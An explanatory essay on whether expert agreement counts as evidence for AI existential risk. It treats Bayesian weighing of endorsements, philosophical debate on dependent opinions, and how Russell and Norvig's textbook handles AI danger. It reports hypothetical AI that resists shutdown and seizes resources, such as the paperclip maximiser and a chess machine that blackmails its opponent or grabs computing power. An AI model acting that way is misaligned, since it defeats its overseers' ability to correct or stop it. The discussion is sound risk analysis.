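# Whether expert agreement on AI existential risk is evidence: the case of Russell and Norvig's textbook

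## What is claimed when experts are cited for AI existential risk?

AI existential risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's future. Nobody has a record of past cases from which to calculate its probability, so people who want to persuade others that the risk is real often point to who believes in it. Prominent computer scientists have publicly said they worry about it, and the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, discusses it. How much these facts should change a listener's mind is a question about evidence that people can study without first settling how large the risk is.

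The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, made an appeal of this sort in October 2013. *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* begins with the textbook's standing: 1,200 universities use it, and it was then the 22nd most-cited publication in computer science. The post then reproduces passages on dangerous AI from the third edition and ends by welcoming the "mainstream academic exposure" for MIRI's own work. MIRI doesn't argue that Russell and Norvig are right, but the post doesn't need that argument if its purpose is to show that the concern is no longer a fringe view.

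The blogger Scott Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) helps explain why people cite experts on this question. He recalls that around 2007, people who raised the subject were told that only internet crackpots believed in it. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk voiced concern, the reply became that these were clever outsiders and no real expert agreed with them. Alexander responded with a list of real experts who shared the concern.

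### The risk and the worry behind it

The usual definition of an existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) applies the term to any threat of premature extinction for the intelligent life that began on Earth, or of drastic and permanent destruction of the future that such life could have had. Extinction is one of his four classes of existential risk. In the other three, humanity survives but stagnates permanently, reaches technological maturity in an irremediably flawed form, or reaches it in good shape and then ruins its prospects. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever it does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe would be premature extinction.

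Much of the discussion concerns superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans in practically every field. The phrasing comes from Bostrom's earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among these fields and leaves open how anyone would build such a system.

The core worry is that people will build a very capable system whose objective differs from what they really want, and then be unable to correct it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) retells Bostrom's best-known illustration, in which a superintelligence has the trivial task of making as many paperclips as possible. It calculates that it could make more by converting the Earth, including its inhabitants, into a paperclip factory. Its overseers would then want to switch it off, but it would make no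 paperclips once switched off. Resisting shutdown therefore serves its objective, as does acquiring resources, and none of this requires malice. Researchers call a system corrigible if its overseers can easily correct it, and the fear is that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong objective would not be.

Burden and colleagues examine several premises in that story that are open to dispute: whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly, whether advanced AI will take the form of a single general agent, whether it will pursue goals at all in the relevant sense, and whether designers would select against the dangerous tendencies. They judge that the argument remains at least plausible. They also describe routes to existential catastrophe that involve no disobedient machine, such as deliberate misuse by people, or AI-driven weapons and sensors that make nuclear war more likely. Expert endorsements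 are therefore hard to count, because researchers can all truthfully say that they take AI existential risk seriously while meaning different things. They may have in mind the paperclip story or a nuclear exchange, and they may mean extinction or a future in which people live on without control over anything important.

### The argument in steps

Two more terms are necessary. A person's credence in a claim is how confident they are in it, as a number from 0 to 1. An endorsement is any public sign that an expert takes AI existential risk seriously. The argument from expert opinion then goes like this:

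1. Experts endorse the concern about AI existential risk.
2. Their endorsement tracks the truth: they would be less likely to give it if the concern were baseless.
3. So a person who learns of the endorsement should become more confident in the concern.

Anyone can check the first step once they have decided who the experts are. The argument depends mostly on the second step, which people who cite experts tend to leave out. MIRI's post uses the number of universities that use the textbook as a proxy for it. That number is good evidence that Russell and Norvig know how AI systems work, but weaker evidence that they can foresee what much more powerful systems would do.

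Katja Grace and Nathan Young set out a more careful version in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), published by AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field. Expert opinion is the last of the ten arguments. Its first premise is that certain groups are best placed to judge the risk, and its second is that the median members of these groups often put substantial credence on human extinction or similar disempowerment. They then give the counterargument that most of these groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting, and that none, to AI Impacts' knowledge, has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

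That counterargument does not refute either premise. "Best placed" is a comparison, so a group can be better placed than everybody else and still know very little. The counterargument is an objection to step 2 above, the unstated link between being best placed and being right.

The argument from expert opinion also differs from the other nine on the list, which each describe a way in which AI might go badly, such as rapid change outrunning human decisions or competition pushing everyone towards an outcome that nobody wanted. Expert opinion describes no mechanism, and the same form of argument could be used for any other risk. That can be a strength, since people who cannot assess the technical arguments can still use it. But the argument is only as good as the process by which the experts formed their views.

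### Who counts as an expert

When *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter was surprised that expert opinion came out as the least compelling of the ten. Another replied that it depends on who counts as an expert, and that AI experts in particular had a terrible record of predicting the future of AI.

Several groups could count as experts on AI existential risk. AI Impacts names AI researchers, forecasting experts, experts on AI risk, relevant social scientists, "and some others". In *AI Timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, doubted that any job or credential fits. He was writing about when AI will transform the world, but the same difficulty applies to judging how likely it is to end it. His questions spanned AI, neuroscience, economic history, probability theory and several other fields.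 He argued that relying on AI researchers alone would be like relying on solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. They have part of the picture, but building something is a different activity from forecasting its effects.

Alexander drew the circle much more tightly, because he was answering people who would accept nobody except AI researchers. His criteria were these:

- The person had to be among the most prestigious researchers: a full professor at a good school with many highly cited papers, or a very well-respected scientist at a big company.
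- The person had to work in AI and machine learning.
- The person had to have made several strong statements in support of some view about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI".

Twelve people qualified for the list, which starts with Russell and ends with Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good. The list is strong by any ordinary standard of eminence.

The "and/or" in the third criterion is a problem, though, because a researcher can expect a singularity without fearing it. In this literature, a singularity is a point at which machines improve themselves so fast that humans fall far behind. The roboticist Hans Moravec is on the list, and in the book blurb that Alexander reproduces, he embraces intelligent robots as humanity's evolutionary heirs. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision, wrote that superhuman AI might arrive within 20 to 30 years.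 He mostly declined to say whether that would be good or bad, though he placed himself outside the "super-optimistic camp". Both accept that AI may become enormously powerful, but this is only one premise of the worry, and people who accept it need not accept the rest.

Alexander also said openly that he was compiling a "counter-list". The writer Ramez Naam had recently quoted a few sceptical AI researchers, and Alexander wanted to show that others disagreed. A list compiled for that purpose shows that some researchers endorse the concern, but not what share of the field they make up. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and some of its people had helped Alexander with the post. Within days it published a summary by its co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, quoted the criteria in full but called the article "a comprehensive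 review" of prominent researchers' opinions, although it was not comprehensive and Alexander had not said it was.

### Four kinds of endorsement

MIRI cited a textbook passage. Such a passage shows that two respected authors thought the topic worth students' time, but it need not include a number. Survey answers often do, and they may come from researchers who would never have volunteered an opinion, but the results depend on how the question was worded and who replied.

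The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* is a single sentence calling for the reduction of extinction risk from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center describes the signatories as "a historic coalition of experts", though the subtitle on the same page adds "public figures". Signatories endorsed a sentence someone else wrote, and it gives no probability of extinction, so their signatures don't show how likely they think extinction is.

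Experts choose their own words in personal statements, which can be vague or exact. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act on the intended values), as now seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, but "meaningful" could mean 2% or 40%. The departing Anthropic employee in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gave a lower bound on the probability and a time frame of ten years, which is far more informative about what he believes, whether or not his reasons are good.

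Some reported opinion falls outside all four kinds. For example, Russell once wrote that senior people who had never shown concern in public were privately starting to take the issue very seriously. He may have been right, but nobody else can count these people.

### Three conclusions

Step 3 tells the listener to become more confident in "the concern", and that phrase covers at least three different claims:

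1. The concern is not crankery: an informed and sensible person could hold it.
2. The concern deserves research and attention from policymakers.
3. The probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is high.

The first claim needs very little evidence. If a sceptic says that no real AI researcher worries about superintelligence, a handful who do are enough to refute him, even if thousands of their colleagues disagree. Alexander's list and a passage in a textbook are both well suited to this purpose, even though some names on the list do not quite belong.

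The second conclusion requires more, though not a high probability of catastrophe. Bostrom argues that even a small probability of existential catastrophe could matter greatly in practice, given what is at stake. Some of the best-known sceptics of the time accepted a version of this. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI lab, told an interviewer that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, people should still think about it and design precautions. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research said that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. Alexander quotes both men and concludes that believers and sceptics wanted nearly the same thing: a few bright people working on the problem, without panic or bans. He acknowledges that the two sides seriously disagreed about how soon the work had to start.

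Karnofsky goes further and argues that the second conclusion does not depend on expert agreement. He concedes that no robust consensus supports his claims about transformative AI, but still thinks people should act on them. His reason is that if everyone ignored hypotheses that lacked a consensus, it is hard to see how a true one could ever gain acceptance.

Some people also reject the second conclusion, for reasons that citing worried experts does not address. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the preoccupation with extinction, has questioned how far such worries deserve serious attention. One common form of the objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. This is a claim about priorities, and a researcher who is an excellent judge of what AI systems might do can still have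 no special authority on which of society's problems should come first.

Endorsements help least with the third conclusion. Suppose that one researcher has a credence of 0.02 in an existential catastrophe from AI and another has a credence of 0.6. Both might sign a statement that calls the risk a global priority, and both might give it several pages in a textbook. A listener who sees only the signature or the pages cannot tell the two researchers apart. The listener learns that each puts the risk above the level at which they would dismiss it, and for a catastrophe of this size that level may be very low. A reader of AI Impacts made a similar complaint about the ten arguments, which he thought blurred "existential risk is possible" with "is likely". Most of the disputes he heard were over whether the risk was below 20% or above 50%, and the 5% figure in the expert-opinion argument was plainly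 not meant to show that catastrophe was likely.

People who cite experts do not always distinguish between the claim that AI catastrophe is likely and the claim that the risk deserves policymakers' attention. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a report by the public affairs channel of Washington State, MIRI's Aaron Scher says that building superintelligence with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". He also cites a survey of AI researchers whose median view is "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". A 10% chance of everybody dying is an excellent reason for policymakers' attention, so the survey supports the second claim well, but it does not support Scher's prediction that catastrophe would follow. Someone who began near Scher's position and then deferred entirely to the median researcher would become much less worried.

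## When is agreement among experts evidence?

An expert's endorsement is evidence about AI only if the expert would have been less likely to give it had the concern been baseless. A likelihood ratio puts a number on how much less likely. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a credence in response to evidence, then takes a short form:

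posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are another way to write a credence. A credence of 5% means 5 chances for and 95 against, or odds of 1 to 19. The listener's odds are called the prior odds before the evidence arrives and the posterior odds afterwards. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If a researcher would have voiced the same worry whether or not the risk was serious, the ratio is 1 and the worry is not evidence, however eminent the researcher.

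### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and treats "the risk is serious" as a claim that is either true or false. A listener begins with a credence of 5% in that claim. Each expert, when asked, endorses it with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. One endorsement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.3 = 2. It turns odds of 1 to 19 into 2 to 19, a credence of 2/21, or about 9.5%.

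A refusal to endorse is also evidence. An expert declines with probability 0.4 if the risk is serious and 0.7 if it is not, so each refusal has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and lowers the listener's credence that the risk is serious. The listener can multiply the experts' ratios if their opinions are independent, meaning that once the listener knew whether the risk was serious, learning some of the opinions would not help the listener predict the others.

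| What the listener learns | Combined likelihood ratio | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One expert endorses | 2 | 9.5% |
| Ten independent experts endorse | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 98% |
| Ten experts endorse, all repeating one source | 2 | 9.5% |
| Six independent experts endorse and four refuse | 2⁶ × (0.4/0.7)⁴ ≈ 6.8 | 26% |

Ten endorsements can leave the listener 98% or 9.5% confident in a claim, depending only on how the ten people formed their views. A list of their names doesn't include that information.

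A majority has no special status in this calculation. The listener should expect about six endorsements in ten if the risk is serious and about three in ten if it is not, so the result is evidence of serious risk if it is closer to six than to three. A five-five split would still raise the listener's credence, to 9.3%, while four endorsements and six refusals would lower it to about 3%.

The result depends on the ratio of 2, and nobody can measure the true ratio for AI existential risk. Suppose a sceptic thinks that experts would endorse the claim with probability 0.6 if the risk is serious and 0.55 if it is not, because frightening ideas appeal to people either way. Ten independent endorsements would then raise a credence of 5% to only 11%. The sceptic and the original listener can therefore agree on who said what and still reach very different credences.

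Some philosophers reject weighing an expert's opinion in this way. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, contrasts treating an expert as an authority with treating them as an adviser. On the authority model, which she attributes to Linda Zagzebski, the expert's word replaces the listener's own reasons. The main argument for this model, from Joseph Raz, is that if an expert is right more often than I am, I do worse when I weigh their opinion and overrule it. Lackey replies that the model leaves people with no rational way to reject an outrageous claim from someone they had taken for an authority. It also gives little help when purported experts disagree, because a layperson has to choose one of them first and may have no independent grounds for choosing. AI researchers do disagree about existential risk, so a listener needs some way of weighing their opinions.

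### What correlation does to a crowd

Most real experts are neither fully independent nor mere echoes of each other. When they give numerical estimates, a simple formula covers the cases in between. Suppose that n people estimate the same quantity, that their errors have the same typical size, and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

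n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

One hundred opinions with a correlation of 0.2 come to 100/20.8, or about 5.

The formula follows from the variance of an average, variance being the usual measure of spread. If each error has variance v, the average of n correlated errors has variance (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r), and the average of m independent ones has variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula. Each person's error has a private part and a part that everyone shares, and averaging removes only the private part, so adding more people soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.2, even a million opinions are no more informative than five independent ones. If individual estimates are typically off by 20 percentage points, the average of a hundred independent estimates is typically off by 2, while the average of a hundred estimates with this correlation is off by about 9.

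This rule is for averages, and it gives wrong answers when used to multiply likelihood ratios. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the ten experts all copied one source and an 80% chance that they all judged independently. Any two of their opinions then have a correlation of 0.2. By the formula, the ten opinions are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, so a listener who raised 2 to the power of 3.6 would arrive at a credence of about 38% after ten endorsements. The correct answer is just under 10%. Ten independent experts would all endorse a serious risk only 0.6% of the time, whereas copying always produces unanimity, so unanimity is a strong sign that they copied. A six-to-four split would rule out copying and justify the full 26% credence, which makes a divided panel better evidence than a unanimous one in this extreme case.

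### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting the judgment of a large group is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group voting on a question with one right answer and one wrong one. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the voters are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

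The first condition is competence. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time, far more often than a single voter. The second is independence. If 100 of the voters follow the remaining one, who is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time and the other votes add nothing. Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), warns that it is far from clear which real cases meet these conditions, or even how anyone would tell. Whether AI researchers are competent to judge existential risk is disputed.

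Bayes' rule requires less of experts than Condorcet's theorem does. Imagine cautious experts who endorse a serious risk with probability 0.4 and a baseless one with probability 0.1. Most of them would fail to endorse a serious risk, so their majority verdict would be unreliable. But each endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4, and if four out of ten such experts, judging independently, endorsed the claim and six refused, someone who initially gave it a 5% probability should raise that to 54%. A sceptic therefore cannot dismiss a worried minority just for being a minority.

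### Goldman and the guru's followers

Philosophers have mostly discussed these matters as a problem about choosing between rival experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a "novice", who cannot judge the subject directly, could be justified in trusting one expert over another. He lists five possible sources of evidence:

1. the arguments that the experts give, including how well each one answers the other;
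2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials;
4. signs of interests and biases;
5. the experts' track records.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these. His example is a prediction that an eclipse will occur in Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. Ordinary people cannot assess it now, but anyone there can check it on the day, and people whose claims keep passing such checks have shown that they know something. Predictions of human extinction are unusually hard to check this way. Nobody would be alive to confirm a correct one, and if humanity survives, that does not show that a 5% estimate of the risk was wrong.

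Agreement from other experts is the source that matters most for lists and surveys, and Goldman is wary of it. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Counting the followers adds nothing to the guru's own opinion, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as he is. Goldman proves the point with likelihood ratios. If two people, X and Y, both believe a claim, the ratio for their joint belief is the product of two fractions:

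- the probability that X believes the claim if it is true, divided by the probability that X believes it if it is false;
- the probability that Y agrees with X if the claim is true, divided by the probability that Y agrees with X if it is false.

If Y follows X blindly, Y is certain to agree with X whether X is right or wrong, so the fraction for Y is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The fraction is also 1 if Y agrees with X 80% of the time in both cases. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

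He describes two ways that can happen. Y may reach the belief independently of X, like a second eyewitness or a scientist with a separate experiment. Or Y may listen to X's reasons, look hard for flaws that X missed, and accept the claim after finding none.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should treat experts' opinions as independent unless they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field often share an influence, even when they haven't influenced each other. If he is right, anyone who treats the number of experts who agree as evidence has to show that their opinions are independent. Goldman also argues that when experts disagree, a small group of reliable and independent people can outweigh a larger group that takes its views from its leaders. He says that creationists would not become more credible by outnumbering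 evolutionary scientists.

### Can a dependent opinion still add something?

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea. Goldman shows this using the principle that an opinion adds no evidence unless it is independent of the others. Coady argues that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. He does think the principle is close to an important truth, which he illustrates with what economists call information cascades, in which people copy earlier choices instead of using their own information. He ends with a qualified defence of counting experts.

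Lackey made a more detailed case for dependent opinions in 2013. *Belief Dependence* (Barnett 2019) explains her argument using a student who cheats in a logic exam. The student can see the answers of three classmates who are equally good at logic. Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad both have another. The student at first counts this as two against one, but then remembers seeing Chad copy from Beth.

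Lackey replies that it depends on how Chad copied. If he checked Beth's working before accepting it, her answer has passed a test that Anna's has not. Even if he only satisfied himself that Beth was good at logic, his choice is some evidence that she is. If he would have copied anything from anybody, his answer is worthless, but Lackey thinks Chad's irrationality explains this without any general principle about dependence.

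Barnett thinks the principle is still necessary, and his main example is about telling the sex of chickens. Dawn uses a method based on how a chicken moves its head, and millions of other people use one based on how it struts. Each method is right 90% of the time, and everybody applies their method perfectly. Dawn judges a particular chicken female, while the millions judge it male. An onlooker should think the two answers about equally likely, since one method has failed and there is no reason to suspect either more than the other. The millions are all perfectly rational and may never have met, but their judgments count as one because their shared method was bound to give them all the same answer. On Barnett's account, an opinion adds no evidence when someone could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions already known.

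His account also explains why a checked opinion is different. Say that Beth is right five times in six, and that Chad has a 50% chance of catching and correcting her mistakes. An onlooker with no other information should be 83% confident in Beth's answer. If Chad checks it and agrees, that confidence should rise to 91%, because he always agrees when she is right but only half the time when she is wrong. If he had worked independently, with the same reliability as Beth, his agreement would have raised it to 96%.

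The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Goldman's second route to an opinion of one's own is much the same as Lackey's careful copying, and Goldman, Lackey and Barnett all agree that a parroted opinion adds nothing. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the debate by Alves and Posselt, gives an example closer to real research, in which two experts separately form the same belief by reading the same new book. Each brings their own expertise to it, so a novice who hears from both has more reason to accept the belief than a novice who hears from one. An AI researcher who came to fear existential risk by reading somebody else's book may therefore add some evidence beyond the author's opinion. How much depends on how likely the researcher would have been to reject the book's argument if it had been bad.

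As the chicken example shows, expert agreement can be weak evidence even when the experts never influenced each other. Two researchers may have extended the same trend or relied on the same analogy, and if that reasoning fails, it fails for both of them.

### When knowledge explains a consensus

Miller asks what best explains a community's agreement. He holds that outsiders can infer the truth of a claim from the consensus only when shared knowledge is the best explanation. They have to rule out three others: the experts may have been lucky, something such as a common bias may have misled them all, or they may have agreed for reasons unrelated to truth. As an example of the third, he cites a 1956 report on atomic radiation from the US National Academy of Sciences. Leading geneticists hid their disagreements about safe doses in the report because they worried that physicists would otherwise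 claim the subject for themselves, and because they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

Miller gives three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation:

1. Social calibration: the experts use the same standards of evidence and the same basic concepts, so that they really are agreeing about the same thing.
2. Apparent consilience of evidence: several different kinds of evidence all seem to support the claim.
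3. Social diversity: the people who agree differ in background, interests and sources of money.

Without calibration, people can agree on wording that they understand differently. On one account that Miller cites, governments at a 1994 United Nations conference in Cairo agreed on a document about population partly because it left terms like "family planning" open to different readings. To show why diversity matters, Miller imagines that many kinds of studies all find that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and that tobacco companies turn out to have helped pay for every one of them. The evidence still appears to converge, but the companies' funding now explains the agreement better than the idea that passive smoking is harmless.

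Different biases can also push people towards the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, when the cause was a bacterium. Miller gives several separate reasons why the error lasted. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies made money from medicines that patients had to keep taking. No single influence explained the consensus, so looking for one would not have revealed a problem.

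Miller also argues, against Goldman, that scientists who argue with each other and divide up the work reach better-founded conclusions than scientists who work alone, even though they influence each other's beliefs. He thinks outsiders should look for variety in the evidence, and that separation between the scientists is only a rough sign of it. Outsiders also shouldn't expect unanimity. If each of a hundred people independently has a 95% chance of believing a claim, the chance that all of them do is only about 0.6%, but the chance that at least ninety do is almost 99%.

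All three of Miller's conditions come in degrees. A consensus that fails them may still be correct, but the agreement adds nothing to the reasons the experts already had. Experts do not widely agree that an existential catastrophe from AI is likely, so the conditions mostly apply to weaker claims, such as that the risk deserves attention. The evidence for these claims is largely arguments about systems that nobody has built yet, so it is hard to say what would count as several different kinds of evidence.

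### Experts who report probabilities

In most of these examples, experts either accept a claim or reject it. But when researchers are asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction, they usually give a probability, which makes it much less clear what counts as agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it can be useful to count any difference in confidence as disagreement. By that standard, a researcher who says 0.5% disagrees with one who says 50%, even if both accept that the risk is "not negligible".

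A probability also has no fixed direction as evidence. If a well-informed expert says 5%, this should push up a listener who had thought 0.1% and push down a listener who had thought 40%. Nor do ten experts who each say 5% add up to near-certainty, as the ten endorsements in the worked example did. If they all have the same information, the listener has ten reports of a 5% risk and should end up somewhere near 5%. (If each of them had separate evidence that raised their credence to 5% from something much lower, the combined evidence could justify a higher figure than any of them gave, but a bare list of numbers does not reveal this.)

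Averaging the numbers also requires choosing a method. The ordinary average of 0.5% and 50% is about 25%. Multiplying the odds and taking the square root, which gives their geometric average, yields a probability under 7%. People defend both methods, and here the choice between them changes the answer almost fourfold, even though it involves no claim about AI.

### Four tests

So far, the listener has heard from every expert in the example. But people often hear only from the experts someone chose to quote. This can produce a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people heard from differ from the people one wants to know about. Suppose that three of the ten experts endorse the claim and seven refuse. Someone who knows all ten answers should lower their probability for the claim from 5% to under 1%. If a campaigner shows the listener only the three endorsements, and the listener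 doesn't allow for that selection, the listener will raise it to 30% instead.

A more careful listener, who knows that the campaigner went looking for three supporters among the ten and found them, should move only to about 8%. In a field of thousands, the search would almost certainly succeed whether or not the risk was serious, so the listener would learn almost nothing from its success. Scott Alexander's list of twelve eminent researchers came from this kind of search.

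Anyone who wants to weigh an endorsement of AI existential risk therefore has four things to find out:

1. What exactly do the experts agree on? It could be a probability, a policy priority or a phrase that each of them reads differently.
2. Are they competent on this question, in the sense that they would be less likely to endorse the concern if it were baseless?
3. How independent are they, once one allows for shared sources and shared methods as well as direct influence?
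4. How did these opinions, and not others, come to the listener's attention?

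## What does Russell and Norvig's textbook say, and what does that show?

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig have published four editions of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in 1995, 2003, 2010 and 2020, and what they wrote about the dangers of AI changed a great deal between the first and the last. People who cite the textbook on AI existential risk often leave out the edition, but they should include it. In 1995 Russell and Norvig posed an open question on the subject, and by 2020 they were arguing that the whole field needs new foundations.

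### The first three editions

In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, Russell recalls a scene in David Lodge's novel *Small World* where a young literary theorist asks a panel of eminent critics what follows if everyone agrees with them. The critics are thrown because they have only thought about winning. It struck Russell that the leaders of AI could be asked a similar question, since they had always aimed at human-level or superhuman machines but had given little or no thought to what would happen if they succeeded. So when he and Norvig wrote their textbook a few years later, they called its last section "What If We Do Succeed?". Russell says the section points to possible good and bad outcomes and reaches no firm conclusions.

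In the second edition (2003), the chapter on *Philosophical Foundations* opens with philosophers who tried to prove that machines cannot act intelligently, some of whom wanted AI research to stop for that reason. Russell and Norvig quote one who wrote in 1993 that the dominant approach had no chance of producing durable results and that the money should go elsewhere. So the first argument for stopping AI research that a student read in this chapter was that the research would fail.

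The third edition has the passages that MIRI quoted in 2013. They come from section 26.3, on the ethics and risks of developing AI, which lists six risks:

1. People might lose their jobs to automation.
2. People might have too much or too little leisure time.
3. People might lose their sense of being unique.
4. People might put AI systems to undesirable uses.
5. The use of AI systems might result in a loss of accountability.
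6. The success of AI might mean the end of the human race.

The textbook gives the first five risks a paragraph or two each, and the end of the human race three and a half pages. An old version of Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* says the textbook "assesses" that superintelligence might mean the end of the human race. "Assesses" is too strong, because the words are a heading, and the textbook uses "might" in the same way when it warns of too much leisure time.

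In those pages, Russell and Norvig ask whether an AI system poses a bigger risk than ordinary software, and they look at three ways it could go wrong:

- **It misjudges the state of the world.** A missile defence system could mistakenly detect an attack and launch a counterattack that kills billions.
- **It has the wrong utility function**, the formula that scores how good each outcome is. Designers might tell a system to minimise human suffering over time. Since people find ways to suffer even in paradise, the system's best option is to kill everyone as soon as possible.
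- **It learns its way into behaviour that nobody intended.** Russell and Norvig call this scenario the most serious of the three and the only one unique to AI.

Russell and Norvig use other people's arguments to explain the danger from learning. They quote I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. They also summarise a 2008 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who wanted designers to build in "friendliness", a desire not to harm humans, from the start. A fixed set of values would not be enough, because values change. If people in 1800 had given a very powerful AI their morals, it would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But a system that can revise its values might decide that killing humans is acceptable because their brains are primitive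 compared with its own, just as humans justify killing annoying insects.

Russell and Norvig also cite the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who suggested in 2008 that even a harmless-looking chess program could endanger society. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had similarly suggested that a program set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, might take over all of Earth's resources to build bigger computers.

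The LessWrong user who posted extracts from the fourth edition in 2020 remembered the third edition's treatment of AI risk as a survey of what various scholars had said. That is mostly right, but Russell and Norvig also rank the dangers and conclude that a program that can learn and alter itself needs safeguards, even if people only want it to play chess. This conclusion is sensible, but it commits them to very little, since engineers put safeguards on lifts too.

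### What changed in the fourth edition

The NZ Herald reported that Russell, while preparing the fourth edition, admitted that the earlier ones "got it all wrong". In that edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (2020) moved the subject from the second-last chapter to the first, and this time made the argument themselves.

Their target is what they call the standard model, in which people give a machine a fully specified objective and the machine pursues it. In the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, the argument runs as follows:

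1. Artificial tasks such as chess come with an objective. Real tasks don't. The objective of a self-driving car seems to be to arrive safely, but every road carries some risk, so a car that put safety above everything would stay in the garage. Someone has to decide how much risk is worth how much progress, and how much the car may annoy other drivers along the way.
2. People will therefore make mistakes when they write objectives. The problem of making the machine's objective match what people really want is the value alignment problem.
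3. In a laboratory, researchers can fix a bad objective by resetting the system and trying again. That stops working once capable systems act in the real world.
4. The more intelligent the system, the worse the consequences of a wrong objective. A chess machine that could reason beyond the board might blackmail its opponent or seize extra computing power. There would be nothing insane about this, since its designers had told it that winning was all that mattered.
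5. Nobody can anticipate every way in which such a machine might misbehave. So designers should build machines that pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain about what those objectives are.

Few people would dispute the first two steps. Most of the disagreement about AI existential risk concerns the fourth, which Russell and Norvig state in one sentence and illustrate with the chess machine. Their example shows that a more capable machine has more ways of pursuing a bad objective. To conclude that this leads to extinction, a reader also has to believe that people will build machines far more capable than themselves, and that nobody will notice and correct the error in time.

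Russell and Norvig come closer to those questions later in the first chapter, in a section on the risks and benefits of AI. They quote a 1951 lecture by Alan Turing, who expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers and eventually take control. They also describe the "gorilla problem." About seven million years ago, one primate lineage split into gorillas and humans, and today the gorillas have essentially no control over their future. They write that if success in AI would put humans in the gorillas' place, then perhaps people should stop work on it and give up the benefits.

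Russell and Norvig add that if superhuman AI arrived from outer space in a black box, it would be wise to be cautious about opening the box. But people design these systems, so if machines did take control, "it would be the result of a design failure". This is a claim about the cause of a takeover, and it doesn't indicate how likely one is. Plenty of bridges have collapsed because of design failures, so the claim isn't reassuring by itself.

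Russell and Norvig want to avoid the kind of design illustrated by the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. They credit the warning to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Russell and Norvig propose that we stop putting a definite purpose into machines.

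### The off-switch result, with numbers

The fourth edition also supports this answer mathematically, by showing that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective. A small example with invented numbers shows why.

A machine is considering an action on behalf of its owner. It gives a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to her and a probability of 0.4 to its being worth −20. The machine wants only what is best for the owner, and it has three options:

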